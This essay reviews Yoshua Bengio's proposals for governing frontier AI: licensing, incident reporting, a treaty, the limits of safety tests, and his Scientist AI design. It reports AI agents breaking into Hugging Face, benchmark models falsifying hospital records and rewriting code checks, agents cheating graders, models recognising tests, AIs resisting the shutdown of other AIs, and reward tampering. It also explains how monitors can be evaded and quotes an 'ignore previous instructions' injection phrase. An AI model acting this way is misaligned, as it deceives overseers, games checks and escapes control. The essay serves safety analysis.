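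Leaving this open probably made the call easier to sign. According to CoinGeek, the signatories include the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. That ban is a red line enforced by inspectors, but unlike the AI call, it specifies what is forbidden. The deadline for agreeing on AI red lines is less than four weeks away. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that in late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework.

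In December 2025, Bengio argued in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) that national rules are not enough to address three threats, which he later also named to the Security Council: misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. Measures against one can worsen another. For example, if governments restrict AI to a few organisations to keep it away from terrorists, those organisations can more easily dominate everyone else. Bengio therefore wants countries to manage transformative AI together, as a global public good. He made the same case in a talk summarised in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), saying that AI's development should not be left to markets or geopolitical rivalry.

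The term "public good" fits AI safety much better than it fits frontier AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. Frontier AI meets neither condition, since a company can refuse a customer and computing power is scarce. But if nobody loses control of an AI, everyone benefits, including countries and companies that paid nothing towards safety, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the others.

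### What he asked of the Security Council

By September 2026 Bengio had a concrete case to point to. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without authorisation, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September that neither companies nor governments should build AI capable of doing harm on a large scale. He then gave four requirements:

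- Developers must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train, and also that it is safe to deploy.
- They must monitor and report all security incidents.
- They must hold a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- They must carry liability insurance.

The proof before training is the most demanding of these. Unlike a drug company testing a finished compound, the experts would have no model to test yet. They would have to judge the planned model indirectly, from smaller models, the training method, the security of the computers and the developer's plan for stopping if something went wrong. Tests after training have limits too. But the Hugging Face breach is a good argument for an early check, since AI agents can do damage while their developer is still testing them, before a rule that applied only at release would take effect.

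Bengio also told the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer "no convincing technical solutions". If he is right, no frontier developer could pass his test today, so his rule would effectively ban new frontier systems until somebody found a solution.

Licensing would enforce the requirement for proof, because a regulator who was not convinced could refuse the licence. Bengio didn't name a licensing authority in the speech. In 2023 he had proposed leaving enforcement to national regulators who would follow global minimum standards, which is compatible with the speech. That arrangement would depend heavily on the governments of the few countries where frontier companies are based.

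He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Without these, a company could decide for itself that an escape during testing was an ordinary software bug. A shared record would also let AI developers learn from near misses as well as accidents, as airlines and their regulators do.

If developers had to carry insurance to operate, insurers could charge reckless ones more or refuse to cover them. This could work well for losses such as an AI agent emptying a bank's accounts, but not for the disasters that worry Bengio most, because no insurer has enough capital to pay for them and the very worst would leave nobody alive to claim. Nuclear energy, one of the industries he held up as a model, has the same problem. The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, largely because private insurers would not cover the worst possible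 accident.

### A treaty that could start with democracies

Even perfect licensing of companies would not protect anyone from a government that used safe, obedient AI to dominate its neighbours. Whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligence can exploit its intellectual power, as Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, pointed out. In April 2026 he described to Wiblin the simplest treaty he could imagine. Countries that develop advanced AI would make three promises:

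- to do it safely, with Scientist AI or another method that gives strong assurances
- not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily
- to share its benefits, because the world would otherwise not be stable

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain. Most of its members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks from the countries that already had them. A country that can count on a share of AI's benefits has less reason to race for them. The promise not to dominate is much vaguer. If a company takes over most of a foreign market because its AI is better, governments will disagree about whether that is domination or ordinary trade.

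Bengio wants to prevent one or two companies or governments from controlling very powerful AI. He would ideally have the whole world decide together how to use it, and he calls worldwide democracy a "utopian idea" that he likes. But he would let a smaller group of countries start, beginning with democracies. He doesn't expect companies or governments to share control unprompted, because competition pushes them to cut corners.

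Some possible members are already working together. Canada and Germany jointly fund LawZero, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has often talked about working with the European Union on AI safety, AFP noted. But the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. A coalition without either country would need other leverage, such as access to its markets or to the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Bengio told AFP that all companies, particularly American ones, must comply with future restrictions, but a coalition could force them to comply only in member countries where they wanted to do business.

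Before the AI summit in India in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer, a news site about AI, that he did not expect it to produce treaties. He thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Bengio has compared AI with nuclear weapons since the spring of 2023. In 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, he called for treaties together with verification technology in software and hardware. He likened this to past efforts to avert nuclear catastrophe.

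The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to inspection. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh the material and detect traces of it. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a drive, and an inspector could not tell what it can do just by looking at it. The chips that train a dangerous model can also do ordinary commercial work.

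Chips are the best thing to inspect. In his 2024 post, Bengio answered the claim that treaties are impractical partly by pointing to "hardware-enabled governance", which means building controls into chips. A chip might report roughly where it is, record how much computation it has done, or block a large training job that has no permit. Rival countries could jointly choose who issues the permits.

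Another writer's proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, goes much further. Like Tegmark in 2023, it relies on states being able to track advanced chips. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. States could punish violations with measures ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single country in extreme cases. In 2023, Bengio proposed that countries that ignored the rules face commercial barriers, which are less dangerous but easier to defy.

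Chip controls would miss a lot, because chips already in use may lack the necessary features and smugglers can move others. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a computing threshold that catches every dangerous system this year may miss some next year. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice a giant undeclared training run than a stolen model or a small change to an existing one. They could therefore verify a treaty's limits on the largest projects, but a promise not to dominate other countries would depend almost entirely on trust.

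Somebody must also act when inspectors find a violation. The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, but its board can refer a case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that worked the same way could not force either of them to stop a violation.

Many people doubt that China would comply. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, finds little sign of an agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI arms control, although it argues for a rapid détente based on such an agreement. Bengio appeals to common interest, telling the Security Council that the race threatens every nation and that a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago want the same for their children. The shared danger gives China a reason to want rules, but a government that believed it could control its own systems would still gain by cheating while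 others stopped.

Countries that distrust each other can still agree on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so a deal on them is at least conceivable. Starting with democracies could make a deal harder, though, because China would be asked to join under rules others had written.

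For now the US government is just as large an obstacle. At the Security Council in September 2025, where Bengio also spoke, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. A year later President Trump dismissed warnings about the risks as "hoaxes", AFP reported. The administration's alternative is an accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors hired by the companies under a voluntary promise would provide much weaker oversight than independent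 experts who can stop a training run.

Bengio should take one version of the American objection seriously, because it is close to his own worry about power. An agency that could halt AI development anywhere would be extremely powerful, and whoever captured it would control everyone else's AI. He proposes spreading authority among many countries, which lowers the risk of capture but also makes quick decisions less likely.

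### The scientists' letter and the Barbados meeting

On 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined around 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories want an international body to set standards for containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually publish it. Advanced models would start out cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight. The scientists asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal rules.

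Bengio signed the letter, but it was not his proposal alone. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, as saying "we drafted this letter" after talks with people in AI and computer security. The letter is much narrower than Bengio's speech of three weeks earlier. The duties Reuters describes, setting standards and keeping a register, would not stop a company that ignored the standards, although its headline uses the word "enforce".

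LeCun did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and have little to do with existential risk. Even if he is right, that is a poor reason to oppose the letter, since engineers in other fields use containment standards and incident registers to deal with such failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, objected more directly to new rules, telling Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release as well as incident reporting. As described, his proposal is closer to Bengio's speech than the letter is.

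At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a multilateral framework with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wants governments to develop it within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the work.

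At the summit in Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market, allAfrica reported. The summit's call to action was mostly an appeal to governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South.

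Several of these proposals resemble Bengio's, though he did not make them. Mottley's point about the bank is an argument for liability, and Macron's condition is a form of the commercial pressure Bengio recommended in 2023. Guterres's framework includes independent evaluation and incident sharing, as did Bengio's September speech. In that speech, Bengio had also said he was encouraged that Guterres and many national leaders wanted control of frontier AI, which endorsed their aim but not a particular text. The main elements reported from Bridgetown do not include a licence, compulsory insurance or a duty to prove safety before training.

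Bengio was formally connected to the summit through the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess evidence and gave it no power to make rules. The day before the summit, the panel published a brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse and can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. This advice would be useful to any regulator, but it does not commit governments to the licences or treaties that Bengio campaigns for in his own name.

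## What can safety testing show, in his view?

Bengio wants developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe, but he doubts that current tests can do this. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but in his view passing them is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the most capable models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave better during the test.

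### What a safety evaluation is

A *safety evaluation* is a test, before or after release, of whether an AI system can or does behave dangerously. Testers measure what a model *can* do by trying hard to get it to succeed, for example by asking for help with a pathogen and having biologists judge the answers. Success shows that the model has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may only have missed the right prompt or software tools. To measure what a model *tends* to do, they need a different test that gives it a chance to do something harmful that nobody asked for.

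*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains a good example of a test for tendencies. An AI agent manages a hospital's records and has a target for patient satisfaction. One version of the test orders the agent to reach the target. The other gives it an incentive to do so, and nobody tells it to falsify anything. The open model Qwen3.6-27B honestly reported that the hospital had fallen short when it was ordered to reach the target. When it had the incentive instead, it rewrote the patient file several times, raising the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93, and the hospital passed.

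Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did something similar with hospital bills. When ordered to meet a billing target, it refused to do so by giving patients more expensive treatment codes, but under financial pressure it rewrote the programs that assign and check those codes. A tester who had tried only the order would have passed both models. The benchmark's explanation is that a blunt order makes the conflict with the rules obvious, so the model notices it and refuses.

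It can be hard to tell whether a model has cheated. In its review of earlier research, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one solution, ImpossibleBench. Coding agents get a written specification and a set of automatic checks that contradict it. An agent can pass all the checks only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score proves that it cheated.

### The International AI Safety Report

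The broadest official review of what such tests are worth is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Bengio became its chair that month. It has appeared in several versions:

- May 2024: an interim report for the Seoul summit, from a group of 75 experts, according to TIME
- January 2025: the first full edition, shortly before the Paris summit
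- October and November 2025: two short "key updates", one on AI capabilities and the risks they bring, the other on technical safeguards and risk management
- February 2026: the second full edition, shortly before the summit in India

The report's findings are harder to dismiss as Bengio's own alarm because people with differing views advised on it or reviewed it. According to Bengio's website, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the current Expert Advisory Panel. China is among the 29 and the United States is not, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The panel gives technical advice, and the writers decide what to include. Their senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

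*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new edition also added forecasts and a set of scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The narrower scope is closer to Bengio's own worries. The report's stated reasons for it are that the evidence is thinnest at the frontier and that others, including the UN panel he co-chairs, look at the wider effects.

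The report makes no policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, though he has ultimate responsibility for it. When he calls for licences or a treaty, he speaks for himself, and neither the 29 nations nor the hundred or so experts have endorsed his proposals. A government that dislikes his politics can still use the report's findings.

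### What the report concludes about tests

The January 2025 edition described most evaluations as "spot checks". Testers try a model in a limited number of situations, so they can miss dangers. They can also overestimate or underestimate the model's capabilities because tests differ from the real world.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reached the gloomier conclusion that reliable testing before release had become harder. They described two separate problems. One is the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models often look better in tests than they are. A system may answer expert-level science questions but fail to recover from a simple mistake in a long piece of work, a skill not needed for the exam. For the same reason, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge could exaggerate the danger.

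The other problem is that test results can hide a danger. It had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, and to find loopholes that let them score well without doing what the testers intended. Some models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Tests can be easy to recognise because they often involve invented companies and suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave, and a model trained on much of the internet has also been trained on descriptions of such tests.

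Tests have still changed what companies do. In 2025, several developers could not rule out after testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. They took this precaution even though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

Governments have to make the same kind of decision with less information, a problem the report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

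The 2026 edition shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described the recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He did not contradict the report he had chaired seven months earlier, because a preview falls short of an actual loss of control. But a government that had read the February edition as a reason to wait would have been unprepared for that summer's incidents.

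One way around the dilemma is to agree now on what to do later, as Bengio and his colleagues urged governments to do in 2024. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these commit the company to adding specified protections if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Under its framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model reached the top risk category, until safeguards were good enough. But if a model hides an ability from the testers, the company doesn't learn that the model has crossed the threshold, and the promised protections never take effect.

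The frameworks also typically lack the numerical risk limits that regulators use in aviation and nuclear power, and no standard outside audit checks whether the companies follow their frameworks.

The report describes the dilemma without recommending a response, but Bengio himself favours acting early. When the 2026 edition came out, he told the site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The site listed deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation among the early signs.

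### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose testers want to show that an agent rarely does something dangerous, and they run it *n* times without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, they need that chance to be under 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

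| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The number of trials needed grows quickly, especially for a popular agent. If people use it a million times a day, 2,995 trials without a failure are still consistent with almost 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are flattering answers, but not if they are unauthorised cyberattacks. A realistic trial of an agent that works for hours is too expensive to repeat three million times.

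A more basic difficulty is that the calculation only holds if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) shows that changing the prompt can be enough to invalidate it. The researchers gave agents tasks that they could not complete within the rules. One commercial model broke no rules in 48 trials, which by the formula above puts its violation rate below about 6%. When the researchers changed only the prompt, to push the agent to persist, the same model broke the rules in 13 of 48 trials, or 27%. The first result was accurate for the first prompt, but a customer who wrote a more insistent one could not have relied on it.

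The three open models in the study broke the rules more often throughout, and the same change raised their violation rate from 39% to 69%. Their rate was 42% when a user asked for the basis of each action and 65% when a user simply trusted them. A regulator who set a maximum violation rate would therefore also have to specify the prompts and how the users behave, and developers would then know which conditions to prepare for.

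None of this requires a model to recognise a test. If a model can recognise tests, even a large number of trials can mislead testers. For example, an agent might break the rules in 10% of real tasks but recognise 99% of tests and behave perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only one test in a thousand. Testers who ran 299 trials would see no violations about three times in four, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, when it is 10% in real tasks. If the agent recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

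Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic or replaying tasks from real use. The 2026 edition of the safety report also lists monitors that search a model's internal computations for signs of deception. These would help because they do not rely on the model's visible behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that current versions are not robust or reliable enough.

### Why Bengio expects testing to get harder

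In his September 2026 post on lying and cheating agents, Bengio discussed that year's incidents in general terms. Agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Later that month, he told the Security Council that agents had also altered their answers to hide their cheating, and that many independent experts had validated the evidence. He offered his explanations for this behaviour as hypotheses. If they are right, it could become more severe as AI grows more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

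His explanation starts with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks, and alignment training rewards it for behaviour that human raters, or an AI that predicts their ratings, approve of. Raters can judge only what they see, so a model can also score well by keeping information from them. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and larger models trained for longer get better at finding such behaviour. Bengio therefore suggests predicting what future agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in their place.

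Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, works out the incentives when a monitor punishes the violations it catches. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task. It finishes 20% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and takes away 20 points. Following the rules earns 2 points on average, while breaking them earns 9 minus 2, or 7, so training pushes the agent towards breaking them. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rules earns 9 minus 10, or −1, and training favors following them. But if further training teaches the agent to hide well enough that the monitor catches only a quarter, breaking the rules earns 4 points, which is again more than following them.

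Baum argues that alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. That would explain how a model can discuss safety rules sensibly when asked about them and then ignore them in the middle of a cyberattack. It would also make passing a safety test almost worthless as evidence, since such a test looks much more like alignment training than like ordinary work.

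Bengio calls the present approach a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers find a bad behaviour, train the model to stop it and test again. If the model then passes, either it has improved or the test misses its bad behaviour, and developers cannot tell which from the test. If an AI is smart enough, he told Wiblin, "it's going to find a way to evade our attempts".

Much of computer security is also a cat-and-mouse game, yet banks operate online. Defenders can also layer several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Bengio's case therefore depends on his claim, which Baum also makes, that people may get only one attempt with a sufficiently capable AI. Whether they are right depends on how capable AI systems become, which tests of today's models cannot determine.

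The evidence that training produces such goal-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI looked for them by using invented documents to teach a model what its grader liked and what another authority, such as users or the law, liked. They did this at several stages of reinforcement learning and observed whom the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this result.

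An experiment at Google DeepMind is also awkward for Bengio's account. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. In total, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. The spread fits Bengio's point that agents with overlapping goals have reason to communicate, but the reporting fits less well. He could reply that alignment training had rewarded honesty, but a theory that explains both the cheating and the reporting is hard to test. The experiment also shows that testing a single agent isn't enough, because an agent working alone would have had no trick to copy.

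### Should governments require tests they cannot fully trust?

Much of what Bengio tells governments about misbehaving AI comes from tests, which is a strong reason to keep them. According to a commentary in Newsday, the UK government's AI Security Institute caught and stopped an agent that was deceiving people outside the test to finish a difficult task. In July the institute said that every new model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. These results show that models don't yet hide all their misbehaviour from government testers. But the institute expects such behaviour to become harder to detect, so tests may be less informative in a few years.

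Reports from ordinary use can fill some of the gaps, because there is no test for the model to recognise. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected thousands of cases from users of the social network X and found that AI systems were lying to people or disobeying them nearly five times as often as six months earlier, Common Dreams reported. The figure is hard to interpret because more people were using agents and looking for misbehaviour, and users can't report deceptions they don't notice. Still, such reports could alert a regulator to problems that no laboratory had thought to test for, which is one use for the shared incident reporting that Bengio wants.

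The case against relying on tests is that a pass can do harm. A minister may let a certified system run a power grid, whereas without a test the minister would know that nobody had checked it. The company also has a strong incentive to keep adjusting its model until it passes, and Bengio fears this process will select for models that are better at hiding unsafe behavior.

He is most worried about companies using AI to design the next generation of AI. He told Wiblin that this was the "most crazy, dangerous bet", since a model that seems honest may be "just pretending". He wants the bar to be extremely high before anyone allows it. Wiblin thought companies would most likely have an AI monitor itself and feel reassured when it flagged nothing. Much of this work happens before any public release, which strengthens his case for checks before training. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know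 Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) is about the danger of such internal, often private development.

Bengio has a low opinion of the tests that independent assessors would use, so his demand for independent assessment makes more sense if assessors examine more than test scores. Fortune reported his view that independent third parties need to look more closely at the companies' safety methods, which would include how they trained a model and what they rewarded. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Bengio also asked for controls to detect deception and self-replication, and for an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. The off-switch could stop a failure that nobody had predicted, provided someone noticed it in time.

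A sensible rule would let a failed test stop a release, since a model that has done something dangerous in a test can do it elsewhere. When the possible harm is very large, developers should need more than a passed test to release a model. This rule would sometimes block a harmless model because of an artificial scenario, and it gives developers no clear way to earn approval. Bengio accepts these drawbacks because he thinks developers should look for assurance in the training method itself. According to Baum's paper, such a method would have to make a system safer with more training, whereas today more training can make a system better at evading its monitor.

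## How is his alternative design, Scientist AI, meant to work?

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, is meant to estimate what is true without trying to please people or reach goals. Safety tests are meant to catch an AI that hides its goals, but he would rather train one that has no goals to hide. He published the first version of the design on 7 May 2023, about six weeks after the pause letter. That AI would never have acted in the world, but by April 2026 he was explaining how to build an agent from Scientist AI.

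### A physicist who never does an experiment

In *AI Scientists*, Bengio compared the AI he wanted to a theoretical physicist who never does experiments. It would read the scientific literature, including the results of other people's experiments, and write something like scientific papers proposing theories to explain them. People would decide what to do with these papers. Nobody knows how to align an AI's goals reliably with human values, but developers would not need to know this for an AI that had no goals and took no actions.

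The post, Bengio's first sketch of a safe AI without agency, describes two neural networks. One, which he called the "AI Scientist", generates theories. The other learns from the AI Scientist to answer questions. He called it the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. He considered the AI Scientist on its own the safest kind of AI.

Alongside the design, he suggested that governments ban powerful AI that acts autonomously "unless proven safe". He also proposed an early version of the guardrail, a check on what other AI systems do. Before a system carried out an action, a network would estimate the probability of major harm and reject the action if that probability exceeded a tiny threshold set by people. Unlike a test before release, this check would cover every action in its actual circumstances.

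### Why training gives AI goals that nobody chose

By February 2025 the post had grown into a research plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) blamed AI's unwanted goals on imitation of people and reinforcement learning, the two main methods companies use to train it.

People write with goals in mind, so a network that learns to continue their text also learns to write like someone who is lying or protecting himself. Which kind of person it imitates depends on the prompt, and developers cannot foresee every prompt. Instructing the model to make only true statements does not guarantee that it will, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the training text includes examples of this.

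In April 2026 Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a newer example, in which AI models had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He found this hard to explain by rewards, because protecting another AI doesn't obviously help a model complete its task. His guess was that the models were imitating people, who do protect others like themselves. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had found the same behaviour in models trained only to imitate text.

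Reinforcement learning can go wrong even when developers reward exactly the right thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent in a video game got a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was later somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

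Their most alarming case is reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the system that sets its rewards. They compare the AI to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly can just take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so an AI that understood this could get the highest possible reward by controlling the memory. To keep that reward, it would have to stop people from switching it off or correcting the number.

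The coin experiment fits this argument poorly, because the agent learned to pursue the end of the level rather than the reward that had happened to come with it. An AI trained on many tasks might likewise develop a jumble of habits and not pursue its own reward. The failure to find reward-seeking in the open model Olmo 3 is consistent with that possibility. Bengio's broader complaint stands either way, because the AI would have a goal its developers did not choose.

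### Theories first, then answers

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous in this way only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by giving probabilities, and its training would avoid giving it goals.

The 2025 design has a *world model*, which generates theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both aim at the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities one should assign after combining prior beliefs with the evidence. For a theory, the rule is

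P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The left side is the probability of the theory given the data. It is proportional to the theory's prior probability, meaning how probable it was before the data were considered, multiplied by how probable the theory makes the data. The design gives simpler theories a higher prior probability. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. The longer theory can end up more probable only if it makes the data more than a thousand times as probable as the shorter one does.

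To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories that remain plausible. Suppose two theories about a new drug explain the evidence equally well. One implies a 20% chance that the drug will damage a patient's liver, and the other implies no chance. The right answer is the average, 10%. An ordinary network might settle on the harmless theory and report no danger, because ordinary training does not penalise it for picking one good explanation and ignoring the other.

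The design separates the world model from the inference machine because rules can be much simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large network. Similarly, a physicist can write the equations for a molecule in a few lines and still be unable to work out how it behaves. The world model could generate any number of artificial examples to train the inference machine, so more computing power would bring the answers closer to the posterior without new real-world data. Bengio and his colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, but they fear that today's systems become more deceptive with it.

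It would become safer only if the world model had found the right theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to that of a visually impaired person who has only an altimeter and must find all the mountains in the world. The person can guess from the terrain where another mountain might be, but can never be sure of having found them all. The researchers would start the AI with every theory human scientists have already proposed, which helps with known dangers but not with those no scientist has thought of.

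They had three uses in mind. Scientists could use the AI to find explanations and choose experiments, since a system that estimates its own uncertainty can also calculate which experiment would best distinguish two theories. Companies could use it as a guardrail on AI agents. Researchers could use it to help design smarter AI, instead of giving that job to agents that might deceive them. The team planned to start with the guardrail, making an early version by further training an existing model, in case dangerous agents arrived before the full design was ready.

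### Following one sentence through the system

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reworked the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design now centres on the *Predictor*, a network that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. An *Explainer* generates possible reasons for the Predictor to take into account. Ordinary program code around them, called the *scaffold*, passes questions in and controls what comes out.

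Suppose a hiker writes on a walking forum, "The brown mushrooms in Hollow Wood are safe to eat." (This example is invented, including the numbers that follow.) An ordinary language model would train on the sentence as it stands and learn to produce similar text. Scientist AI would first turn it into a record that this hiker wrote these words on this forum on this date, which is true even if the mushrooms are deadly.

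Most of the training data would take the form "source S said X", which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act. They would record something as "X is true" only if it is a direct measurement, the result of running a program, or a statement that someone has proved. The hiker's post wouldn't qualify, but a laboratory's measurement of toxin in a sample of the mushrooms would.

The same treatment works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", a common trick for hijacking AI systems, they become a record that the page's author wrote them rather than an order for the AI to follow. The scheme depends on a program that can sort a vast body of text in this way, and the 2026 paper lists what such a program must do but does not provide one.

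The Explainer then generates possible explanations for the hiker's post. It must include the possibility that the mushrooms are safe, and it might add that the hiker has confused two similar species. These explanations are also written in the plain form, as hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor has to assign each a probability, so during training it has to learn what might be true of the mushrooms as well as what hikers tend to write about them.

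Suppose the mushrooms had an even chance of being safe before anyone wrote about them, and that a hiker is three times as likely to write such a post if they are safe. The post raises the probability that they are safe to 75%. Then the laboratory finds toxin in its sample, a result 30 times as likely if the mushrooms are poisonous, and the probability falls to 9%. If a hundred people copied the hiker's post, the probability would barely change, because people copy posts whether or not they are true.

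The Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the result of this calculation without carrying it out step by step. It can answer at once, or more slowly with the Explainer's help. In the slower case, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that the laboratory tested the wrong species. Suppose the Predictor gives this hypothesis a probability of 20%. If it is true, the probability that the mushrooms are safe is 75%, as before the test. If it is false, the probability is only 2%. The overall probability that they are safe is then 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 17%. The user can also see the hypothesis and check it.

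### Can it learn what "true" means?

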